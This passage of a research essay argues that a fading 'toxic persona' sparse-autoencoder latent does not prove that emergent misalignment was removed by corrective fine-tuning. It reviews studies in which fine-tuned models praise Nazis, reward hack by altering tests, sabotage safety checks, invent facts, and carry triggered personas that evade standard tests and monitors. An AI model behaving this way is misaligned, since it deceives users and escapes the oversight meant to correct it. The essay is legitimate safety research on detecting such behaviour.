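# Why a Fading Persona Feature Does Not Show That a Disposition Is Gone

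## Persona latents and the step from a lower activation to a removed disposition

A persona latent is a component of a language model's internal activity that becomes active when the model represents a character with consistent traits, such as a cruel villain or a sarcastic adviser. Researchers isolate these components with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Interest in them grew in 2025, when a team at OpenAI linked one to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on bad examples from a single narrow field. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment earlier that year when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

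The OpenAI team found that the latent became more active in GPT-4o when bad examples made the model misaligned, and less active when good examples repaired it. The drop after repair is some evidence that the tendency to misbehave has gone, but it is also compatible with other explanations. Telling them apart depends on what the latent's activation measures.

### Activations, directions and the sparse autoencoder

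For each token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model produces an activation vector, which is a list of $d$ numbers. Many concepts correspond to directions in the $d$-dimensional space of these vectors, and the further a vector extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. The vector's component along a direction is its raw projection, which anyone with access to the activations can compute with a single dot product.

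The hard part is knowing which directions to look at. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns them from data. It builds up a large set of directions, the dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. One entry in the dictionary is one latent. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, defined the version that matters here with two formulas, an encoder and a decoder:

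$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of the $n$ latents, and multiplying by it gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so $z$ is a list of $n$ activations with at most $k$ above zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the columns of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Earlier SAEs kept activations sparse with a penalty that also shrank all of them towards zero, and TopK makes this penalty unnecessary.

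A latent's activation is therefore a different quantity from the raw projection onto its decoder direction. The encoder row determines how active the latent is, and the decoder column determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues initialize the two to be equal, but the training loss does not keep them equal.

With TopK, a latent's recorded activation also depends on the scores of other latents, because only the $k$ highest scores are kept. Suppose that $k = 64$, a latent scores 3.0 on some token, and the lowest score that makes the cut is 2.9. The SAE records an activation of 3.0. If fine-tuning then strengthens a few unrelated latents and raises the cut to 3.1, the SAE records zero, although the latent's own score has not changed. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, encountered this dependence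 in an SAE for GPT-4o with $k = 64$. When they used latents to classify text, they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, which made each latent's value independent of the others.

### What would count as removal

The original model is the chat model before any harmful fine-tuning, the misaligned model is the same model after that fine-tuning, and the corrected model is the misaligned model after developers fine-tune it again on good examples.

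A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across conditions, including conditions that nobody has tested. Write $p_M(c)$ for the probability that model $M$ misbehaves in condition $c$, where a condition might be a type of question, a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) or a requested format. Corrective fine-tuning has removed the disposition if

$$p_{\text{corrected}}(c) \approx p_{\text{original}}(c) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

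It has suppressed the disposition without removing it if the two agree in some conditions, usually those in the test set, but $p_{\text{corrected}}(c)$ stays higher in others.

The baseline in this definition is the original model, which may itself misbehave occasionally. The disposition is removed when the model is no more inclined than the original model to answer ordinary users in a villain's voice. The model can still keep its representation of the persona. A model trained on internet text can portray a villain, and it needs that ability to summarise a novel.

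Training can suppress a disposition without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After the chat training, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original model. This rate is small, and the chat data had clearly prevented most of the misaligned answers, but the standard test did not detect the misalignment that remained.

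Studies in other settings have found similar results. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on a subset of its rules. They report that behaviour was suppressed quickly while the internal representations drifted slowly, and they saw a similar pattern with natural language. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the immediate drop in a behaviour from how well that drop lasts under further training. They found that supervised fine-tuning on good answers often leaves a behaviour that is easy to reactivate. Durability is not quite the same as removal, however. The original model can also learn to misbehave from insecure code, so a quick relapse is informative only if it happens faster than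 the original model's first lapse.

### The discovery of latent #10

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) made persona latents a candidate for monitoring. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, correct or incorrect, in coding and eight other domains such as health, law and car maintenance. They then gave each copy 44 open-ended prompts, including one that asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used a grader model to identify answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The misalignment score is the percentage of such answers.

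They trained their SAE on the base model, the pretrained network that exists before any chat training, because they expected the representations that govern generalisation to form during pretraining. It reads the middle layer of GPT-4o, has 2.1 million latents with 64 active per token, and learned from about 136 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues left it unchanged and applied it to the chat model before and after each fine-tuning. For every latent $i$ they computed

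$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i(\text{fine-tuned}) - \bar{a}_i(\text{original}),$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the latent's activation averaged over all tokens of the test conversations except those in the system message.

They then ranked the latents by $\Delta_i$, averaged over nine models that they had trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice. Latents are numbered by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average increase. Because a latent's activation can increase without affecting the answers, they tested the top 1,000 latents for causal effects by steering the model. For each latent, they added a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations at every token and checked how the answers changed, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten latents stood out, and #10 had the strongest effect.

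In pretraining text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a lawless character. It distinguished these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent.

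Steering the original GPT-4o along the direction made it answer like a comic-book villain. When asked for one wish, it answered with control over the lives of all people. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction made them behave better, but the effect varied. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, negative steering suppressed misalignment almost completely in the model trained on insecure code and less completely in the one trained on bad legal advice.

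The change in latent #10 also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error among the fine-tuned models compared. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in varying proportions and found that the misalignment score first rose above zero at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was already clearly more active at 5%, where the score was still 0%. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests and scored 0% for misalignment.

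Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the finding from GPT-4o and OpenAI's SAE to four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using publicly available SAEs. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, a somewhat stricter comparison that cancelled out changes due to the domain alone. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened latents for refusal and for the assistant's identity. Steering a single latent made an otherwise aligned Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering against misalignment reduced the rate in some misaligned models to about 1%. Steering randomly chosen latents from the same pool of strongly shifted ones had almost no effect.

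They found that only about a fifth of the latents they had picked as plausible persona features could induce misalignment at all, and that across the four models, the size of a latent's shift did not correlate with how strongly it could steer the model. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behaviour depends on that latent.

### What happened to the latent during repair

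Wang and colleagues also tried to realign the GPT-4o model that they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code, and after 30 to 35 steps of four examples each, or roughly 120 examples, its misalignment score had dropped to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% after 35 steps.

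Later work confirms that such repair takes little data, and that the choice of data matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model misaligned by training on bad medical answers started with a misalignment rate of 28.5%. One pass over 1,712 correct medical answers lowered the rate to 2.4%, while the same number of generic chat examples lowered it only to 14.9%. Correct answers to new medical questions worked as well as correct answers to the questions from the original training.

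These are all scores on standard questions. When Wang and colleagues widened the test to 179 prompts covering more kinds of misbehaviour, every kind declined during repair, but some had not returned to their baseline after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code, the behaviour it was originally fine-tuned on, than the model repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain more effectively reverses the harmful fine-tuning, whereas training in another domain is "mainly effective at suppressing the misalignment generalization".

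The paper reports in an appendix that the activation of latent #10 fell broadly in step with the misalignment score during the repair. In the model repaired with health advice, however, it did not return to baseline.

The health-repaired model's misalignment score was close to clean, yet both the latent and the model's code still showed traces of the earlier training. Someone watching the latent would have been right to remain suspicious. But because the latent stayed elevated, this result does not show how often a disposition survives when the latent returns to normal. Measuring that would require a thorough search for misbehaviour in corrected models with normal readings. Vetter and colleagues compared misaligned with aligned models and did not follow a latent through corrective fine-tuning, so their work does not answer the question either.

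### The inference as a chain

Put in full, the argument from a falling latent to a removed disposition has four statements:

1. The latent's average activation on the test prompts fell.
2. So the persona component of the model's activations fell on those prompts.
3. So the model represents the persona less everywhere.
4. So the tendency to misbehave is gone.

Only the opening statement is a measurement. Each "so" brings in an assumption that can be false while the measurement is perfectly correct.

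Inferring the persona component from the average activation requires trusting the measurement. The average runs over many tokens, and it can fall because the text has changed. The recorded activation depends on the encoder and on competition from other latents, as in the example with the moving cut. It also depends on whether a dictionary learned from the base model still describes the network after several more rounds of training. Wang and colleagues raise this last problem. They compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning, so they could expect the representations to stay much the same. They warn that realistic post-training, which is longer and broader, might require other tools such as crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. A corrected model has gone through at least one more round of training than a misaligned one. In the repair experiment by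 Wang and colleagues, that additional round was tiny, so a serious misfit is less likely there than in the 10,000-example repair by Dubiński and colleagues.

Inferring that the activation is lower everywhere because it is lower on the tested prompts means generalising from a sample, usually a few dozen questions of one style. A persona that returns only when a user asks for Python strings may not affect the average over questions about boredom and world rule. The inference also assumes that the model can represent the persona along only one direction. If training has led the model to carry the same information along a different direction, the component along the old one can fall to zero while the persona remains.

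A tendency to misbehave may remain when a persona latent weakens, because misbehaviour may have several causes. Latent #10 was one of ten that could steer GPT-4o towards misalignment. Tom Dupré la Tour later examined the latents that bad advice makes less active, and reported in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* that several of them protect against misalignment. Restoring the most important one, which is tied to the model's normal role as an assistant, brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. As misalignment emerged in GPT-4o, then, some latents became more active and others less active, and monitoring latent #10 doesn't measure the decreases.

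### Why a good alarm can give a poor all-clear

These points don't undermine Wang and colleagues' proposal to use such latents as an early-warning system. For a warning to work, a rise in the latent only has to be a reliable sign of something worth investigating. Steering provides good evidence that it is, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation. Concluding that the disposition is gone requires the converse, that the latent is elevated whenever the disposition is present. This is false if even one hidden route to misbehaviour bypasses the latent.

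The point can be put in terms of probabilities. How strongly a low reading supports removal depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{low reading} \mid \text{disposition removed})}{P(\text{low reading} \mid \text{disposition still there})}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that before the reading the disposition is equally likely to be gone or still present, and that a model without it gives a low reading 95% of the time. If a model that still has the disposition gives a low reading only 5% of the time, then a low reading makes removal 95% probable. If a model that still has it gives a low reading 60% of the time, then a low reading makes removal about 61% probable, not much above the initial 50%.

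The perfect separation of aligned from misaligned models shows that the denominator is close to zero for the models in that comparison, each of which had gone through one round of fine-tuning on either good or bad answers. Corrected models come from a different process, which itself acts on the latent. Wang and colleagues measured how steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona changes its training loss, the quantity that fine-tuning tries to reduce. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning on bad data therefore favours higher activation along this direction, which helps to explain why the latent is so sensitive to misalignment, and fine-tuning on good data favours lower activation. They ran this test on the original model and not on a misaligned one, so extending the result to repair is a plausible inference. If it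 holds, corrective fine-tuning will tend to lower the latent's activation on text like the corrective examples whether or not the disposition survives elsewhere, so a fall does little to show that the disposition is gone.

Misaligned answers may also occur without the latent. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some of the resulting models scored moderately to highly on misalignment while latent #10's activation stayed fairly low. However, these models were often incoherent, and less than 1% misalignment remained once the researchers excluded the incoherent ones. They think a different effect is at work, in which garbled answers sometimes happen to be nasty. The result shows that low activation of latent #10 and a high misalignment score can occur together in GPT-4o, but it provides little evidence about a coherent persona that has survived repair.

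A full return of the latent to its original level is more reassuring than a clean score alone, because the latent was the more sensitive measure in both informative cases where the two diverged. It rose at 5% bad data before the score did, and it stayed up after the health repair, when the score had almost reached zero. This is the best argument for treating a fall in the latent as evidence that the disposition is gone, but it extrapolates from cases in which the latent happened to detect the disposition. If training had tied the disposition to a narrow trigger or moved it to another direction, the latent and the standard score would both look normal.

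## How the choice of prompts and text lowers the average

For each latent, Wang and colleagues report an average over the tokens of test conversations, so the result depends on the conversations as well as on the model. Each conversation includes a user message and may include an assistant's answer. Every token counts equally, so a 400-token answer has twenty times the weight of the 20-token question before it. The average can fall because the answers have changed, or stay low because the prompts don't cover the situations in which the persona appears.

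### Answers that the model wrote itself

If the conversations contain only user messages, every model reads the same text, so any difference in the latent's activation comes from the model. If they also include each model's own answers, the text differs too. That difference can affect the activation because latent #10 also responds to text that the model only reads, such as a villain's lines in a story or a pasted passage that the user has flagged as offensive. Wang and colleagues add that many of the ten latents that steer misalignment seem to track properties of long stretches of text. One vicious sentence near the start of an answer could therefore keep the latent active for the rest of it. A corrected model that no longer writes the sentence loses all of that activation, whether or not the persona has changed.

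Write $a_M(T)$ for the latent's average when model $M$ reads text $T$, and $T_{\text{mis}}$ and $T_{\text{cor}}$ for the answers that the misaligned and corrected models write. The fall from one model to the other then has two parts:

$$a_{\text{mis}}(T_{\text{mis}}) - a_{\text{cor}}(T_{\text{cor}}) = \underbrace{a_{\text{mis}}(T_{\text{mis}}) - a_{\text{mis}}(T_{\text{cor}})}_{\text{change of text}} + \underbrace{a_{\text{mis}}(T_{\text{cor}}) - a_{\text{cor}}(T_{\text{cor}})}_{\text{change of model}}$$

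Suppose the latent averages 2.0 in the misaligned model on its own answers and 1.0 in the corrected model on its own. If it averages 1.2 in the misaligned model on the corrected model's answers, the milder text accounts for 0.8 of the fall and the change in the model for only 0.2. If it averages 0.2 in the original model on those same answers, the corrected model's average is still five times as high.

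The milder text is a real improvement, but the misalignment score already reflects it. The drop in the latent's average activation adds independent evidence only to the extent that it exceeds what the milder wording explains.

### Running every model on identical tokens

The control is to have all three models read exactly the same tokens. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a strict version of this technique on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. The model first answered each question under a neutral system prompt. It then read that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Nadaf used a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to confirm that the answer's tokens were the same both times, then averaged the activation vectors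 over those tokens for each reading and subtracted one average from the other.

The words are identical, so the difference can only come from what preceded them. Nadaf repeated the procedure for questions about medicine, finance, sports and code, and the main directions of difference in the four domains overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would. A model's activations can evidently depend on who is supposed to be speaking even when the words are neutral.

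Nadaf notes that the two system prompts differ in content and length, so they may change more than the speaker's character. Nadaf also notes that an internal difference does not show that the model would act on the description, and examines that question in separate steering experiments.

Nadaf compared one model under two descriptions. A test of repair compares three models, and its control can be cleaner because the system prompt can be identical as well as the text, so that only the models' weights differ. Researchers already compare pairs of models in this way. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of two models on the same input and uses a network to describe the result in words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference between a model's activations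 before and after fine-tuning often indicates the subject of the fine-tuning, even on the first few tokens of random text. Even bland text can therefore reveal a change, at least after narrow fine-tuning.

On a villainous answer, the latent will be high even in the original model, which can make differences between the models hard to see. A bland answer adds little activation of its own, but a persona that takes hold only after the first malicious words will not appear. It makes sense to use both kinds of text by having all three models read answers from the original model and from the misaligned one. The relevant comparison for removal is between the corrected and original models on the same tokens.

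### A persona that appears only in some contexts

In the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues studied, the persona was present on almost every prompt. The average activation of a top latent on any single test question was enough to accurately tell misaligned models from aligned ones. But unrelated instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, separated the models less well than questions chosen to elicit misbehaviour.

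Other training produces a persona with a much narrower range. Dubiński and colleagues tested three interventions against emergent misalignment: mixing good data into the bad, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour expected or acceptable, and is meant to stop the behaviour from spreading to prompts without the statement. All three could bring misalignment on standard questions close to zero. Dubiński and colleagues then added cues that resembled the training data.

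| Training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A question about being bored on a road trip becomes one about a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | System prompt asks for a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | Same system prompt | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
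| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | Same system prompt | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Question presented as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish result is for one question, and the others are averages over eight. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the Python prompt, so the prompt alone does not produce them.

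Only the fourth row is corrective fine-tuning in the sense used here, and it has by far the lowest rate with a cue. The high rates come from models trained on good and bad examples together. Still, Dubiński and colleagues also found that some misalignment remained after corrective fine-tuning in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still misaligned under the Python prompt even after about 43,000 good chat examples.

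The cues can also be hard to predict. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. During training, an inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, the model almost never gave its name as Hitler when it had no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt it nearly always did, and it also did so at substantial rates when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. All of these tests used the distinctive format.

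Conditional misalignment does not always occur, however. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under the classroom cue after training on insecure code that it had written itself for users who requested it for teaching. After training on another model's code, it gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time under the same cue.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a related result from a more realistic pipeline. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training on chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of answering questions.

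Dubiński and colleagues scored answers and did not measure internal features, so applying their findings to persona latents is an inference. If the misaligned answers depend on a persona that appears only with the cue, then a latent that tracks the persona should look normal on prompts without the cue.

The closest evidence from model internals comes from Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The trained models expressed the malicious trait strongly when the trigger was present and stayed near baseline otherwise. Su and colleagues also analyzed internal representations and report that emergent misalignment, triggered personas and persona jailbreaks involve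 overlapping representations of character. This supports the idea that a cue can switch on the same kind of persona that latent #10 tracks. But they installed the trigger on purpose and did no corrective fine-tuning, so their experiment does not show how such fine-tuning changes a latent.

If the inference is right, measuring the latent on prompts with the cue could be more sensitive than counting bad answers. Each answer is scored only as misaligned or not, so at a rate of 0.41% a tester needs hundreds of samples to see one misaligned answer. A latent's average can rise while the misalignment score is still 0%, as latent #10's did in the models trained on 5% bad data.

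### What the mean hides

Suppose that a latent is at 3.0 on one prompt in 200 and at 0.1 on the rest. Its average is

$$\frac{1 \times 3.0 + 199 \times 0.1}{200} = 0.1145,$$

barely above 0.1. In general, if a fraction $f$ of prompts has the high value $h$ and the rest have the low value $b$, the average is $b + f(h - b)$, so a rare context adds little however strongly the persona appears in it. A small change elsewhere can cancel the addition completely. If corrective fine-tuning also lowers the latent from 0.1 to 0.08 on the ordinary prompts, the average becomes 0.0946. That is below the level of an original model that has 0.1 on every prompt, even though the corrected model still reaches 3.0 on one of them.

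Averaging over tokens lowers the average further. If the latent is at 3.0 on only a tenth of the tokens in the affected prompt and at 0.1 on the rest, that prompt averages 0.39 and the whole set averages about 0.101.

Upper percentiles are less affected if they are high enough. Here the 95th and 99th percentiles of the 200 prompt averages are both still 0.1, because the affected prompt makes up only 0.5% of the set, while the maximum is 3.0. For the same reason, the peak is a better measure than the average within a prompt, and Wang and colleagues used the peak activation of latent #10 when they classified persona jailbreaks. However, a single quoted insult can produce a peak in any model. The remedy is again to compare each peak with the original model's on the same tokens.

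Averaging the latent separately for each context can reveal a pattern that the maximum misses. Suppose that a request for Python strings raises the latent from 0.1 to 0.4 on every prompt that contains it. If some ordinary prompts also reach 0.4, the maximum reveals little, but the average over 50 Python prompts is still four times the average over 50 ordinary ones. A single overall rate can also hide differences in behaviour. After the 10,000 chat examples, the GPT-4o model of Dubiński and colleagues gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers under the Python prompt to only two of the eight questions.

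None of these statistics helps if the test set lacks the relevant context. If one prompt in 200 in ordinary use would activate the persona, a random sample of 44 prompts, the size of Wang and colleagues' test, would include no such prompt with probability $0.995^{44} \approx 0.80$. A tester would need about 600 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Choosing prompts deliberately takes far less work, and the training that produced the disposition is usually the best guide to which ones to choose.

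### Prompts from the task that taught the disposition

A standard set of questions can fail to detect that a model was trained to cheat. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that reward hack, meaning they exploit a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The answers passed automated tests by altering the tests, skipping them or hardcoding the expected results. A comparison model was trained on answers that did not cheat. Both models scored 0% on the 44 misalignment questions.

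On those same questions, latent #10 was more active in the cheating model than in the comparison model, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. In further tests, the cheating model misbehaved in ways that had not appeared in its answers to those questions. It was more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it did not have, to remove safety checks when this helped it reach an assigned goal, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

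This result partly supports the use of persona latents, because latent #10 was raised on general questions even though the model had learned to cheat only on code. A disposition learned in one domain can be detectable outside it, so a normal reading on standard questions is some evidence that the disposition is absent. However, the signal was weaker than in the broadly misaligned models, and latent #10 did not cover all of the misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model sabotage safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not increase false claims about tools.

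To find latents that did affect those claims, Wang and colleagues looked at activations on prompts from the three further tests, where the cheating model misbehaved. They found a latent for deception, which was the second most effective at increasing the false claims, and one for descriptions of crimes, which was the most effective at increasing sabotage.

An evaluation of a corrected model should therefore include the kind of task on which the model learned the disposition. For a model misaligned by training on insecure code, the evaluation should include programming requests and general questions in the format of the code data, since Dubiński and colleagues found broad misbehaviour under that format, not just bad code. For a model that learned to cheat on automated tests, the evaluation should include coding tasks with tests the model could tamper with.

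Such prompts should supplement the standard questions, not replace them. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their increase on samples of the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, latent #10 came 58th instead of tenth, and two of the ten latents that steer misalignment dropped out of the top 1,000. So the training data can reveal the main persona latents, but some that matter for general misbehaviour are easier to see on general questions.

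All of this assumes that the tester knows what the harmful data looked like. A developer who caused the misalignment in an experiment knows this, but a company that suspects a few bad examples somewhere in a large training set may not. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester in that position is unlikely to guess the cues. Broader test sets improve the odds of catching unknown triggers, but Dubiński and colleagues consider it unclear whether they do so reliably.

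## When a dictionary trained on the base model fits the fine-tuned model worse

Even if a tester chooses the right prompts and runs all three models on identical tokens, the latent's activation still depends on a frozen SAE trained on the base model. If the corrected model's activations have drifted from those the SAE was trained on, the latent's activation can fall sharply while their component along the latent's direction barely changes.

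### How a small shift can switch a latent off

The effect is easiest to see in an SAE with fixed thresholds. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type that Google released for its Gemma models, each latent has its own threshold. The latent's activation equals its score if the score is above the threshold, and is zero otherwise.

Suppose a persona latent has a threshold of 0.9 and, for simplicity, its score equals the raw projection onto its decoder direction. In the misaligned model the projection is 1.0 on each of four tokens, so the latent averages 1.0. In the corrected model the projection is 0.85 on each, which is only 15% lower but below the threshold, so the latent averages zero.

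With a threshold of 0.8, the same shift would have lowered the latent from 1.0 to 0.85, in line with the projection. The latent also tracks the projection on tokens where the persona is strong, because a projection that falls from 3.0 to 2.55 stays far above either threshold. The distortion is therefore worst when the persona is weakly present on many tokens, roughly as one would expect after a partial repair.

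A change in the length (norm) of the activation vectors can have the same effect. If fine-tuning shortens every vector by 15% without changing its direction, all four tokens in the example fall below the threshold. But most transformers rescale a vector to a standard length before the next layer uses it, so the shortening may hardly affect what the model does. Uniform shrinkage affects a TopK SAE less, because all the scores shrink roughly together and their ranking changes little.

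The weakness of TopK is that the score a latent needs to be active depends on the scores of the other latents. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how easily latents cross this cutoff, using public TopK SAEs for two very small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Setting one active latent to zero changed which latents were active one layer later in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of layers. In those cases, the latents that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. The activation of a typical one changed by 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its underlying score. In a comparable SAE without TopK, whose latents rise smoothly from zero, the latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the total squared change.

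Much of this movement did not correspond to any change in the model. When Li converted the entries and exits back into activation vectors, the result was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the model's activations. The SAE's reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction, which cancelled the excess. On a test of subject–verb agreement, the newly active latents accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the output.

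Li intervened on latents and did no fine-tuning, so the figures don't apply directly to GPT-4o. They do indicate that readings just above the cutoff are fragile. The cutoff was only 6% to 15% of the top score on the same token, so a latent near the top could fall a long way and still pass, while one that had barely passed could disappear after a tiny change.

### Stable activations and unstable latents

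Ordinary fine-tuning also changes latents much more than it appears to change activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Each copy was trained on 2,000 examples, except the tool-calling one, which was trained on 50.

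Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out texts and computed two cosine similarities for each token. One compares the models' activation vectors, and the other compares the latent activations that a frozen JumpReLU SAE produces from those vectors. A cosine of 1 means the compared vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
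|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The latent figures come from the largest of three dictionaries, which has about 262,000 latents. Layer 22 is near the end of the model's 26 layers. The change grew with training, and for sentence inference the latent cosine at layer 22 was already 0.740 after 400 examples.

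Chopra concludes that fine-tuning substantially changes the model's representations and that the high cosine similarity between activations hides this. Chopra reasons that the SAE was frozen, so any change in its latents must reflect a change in the model. Another possible explanation is that the activations changed only modestly and the SAE's thresholds magnified the change.

Chopra's reading has more going for it than the raw cosines suggest. A cosine of 0.96 between two vectors of equal length still allows them to differ by 28% of that length. Activation vectors also tend to share a large constant part, which pushes every cosine towards 1. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a constant part with squared length 9 and, at right angles to it, a part specific to the token with squared length 1. If fine-tuning leaves the constant part alone and turns the specific part until its cosine with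 the old one is only 0.6, the cosine between the whole vectors is

$$\frac{9 + 0.6}{10} = 0.96.$$

An SAE subtracts a learned offset before encoding, which can remove much of the constant part. A latent cosine of 0.557 could then be a reasonable measure of how far the informative part has moved.

But freezing the SAE guarantees only that the change originates in the activations, not that the latents change in proportion. Adding to each original activation a random vector as long as the shift that fine-tuning caused, then encoding the result, would help separate the two explanations. If the latent cosine again fell to around 0.56, the encoder would be magnifying any shift of that size. If it stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning must have moved the activations along directions to which the latents are particularly sensitive. Chopra pushed activations along the main directions of the shift and counted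 how many latents switched on or off, but compared those directions only with one another, so the published figures fit both explanations.

For persona latents, the comparison between tasks matters more than the dispute. At layer 22, training on sentence inference changed the latents more than training on refusals did, and training on mathematics changed them about as much. Neither task was meant to remove a disposition. Large changes in an SAE's latents are evidently a normal by-product of fine-tuning, so a change in one latent can't be interpreted without a comparison. However, the cosine is computed over all the latents, so it doesn't show how many fell or how far any one of them fell.

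### How well base-model dictionaries transfer

The usual measure of fit is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the SAE's squared reconstruction error by the squared deviation of the activations from their mean, summed over tokens $t$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$. A badly mismatched SAE can score above 1.

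The first transfer tests, in 2024, gave mixed results. SAEs trained on the base models of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on the chat versions themselves. Base-model SAEs failed on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differed unusually far from the base model's. On a version of Gemma 2B further fine-tuned on Python code, they reconstructed activations far less accurately than guessing the mean would.

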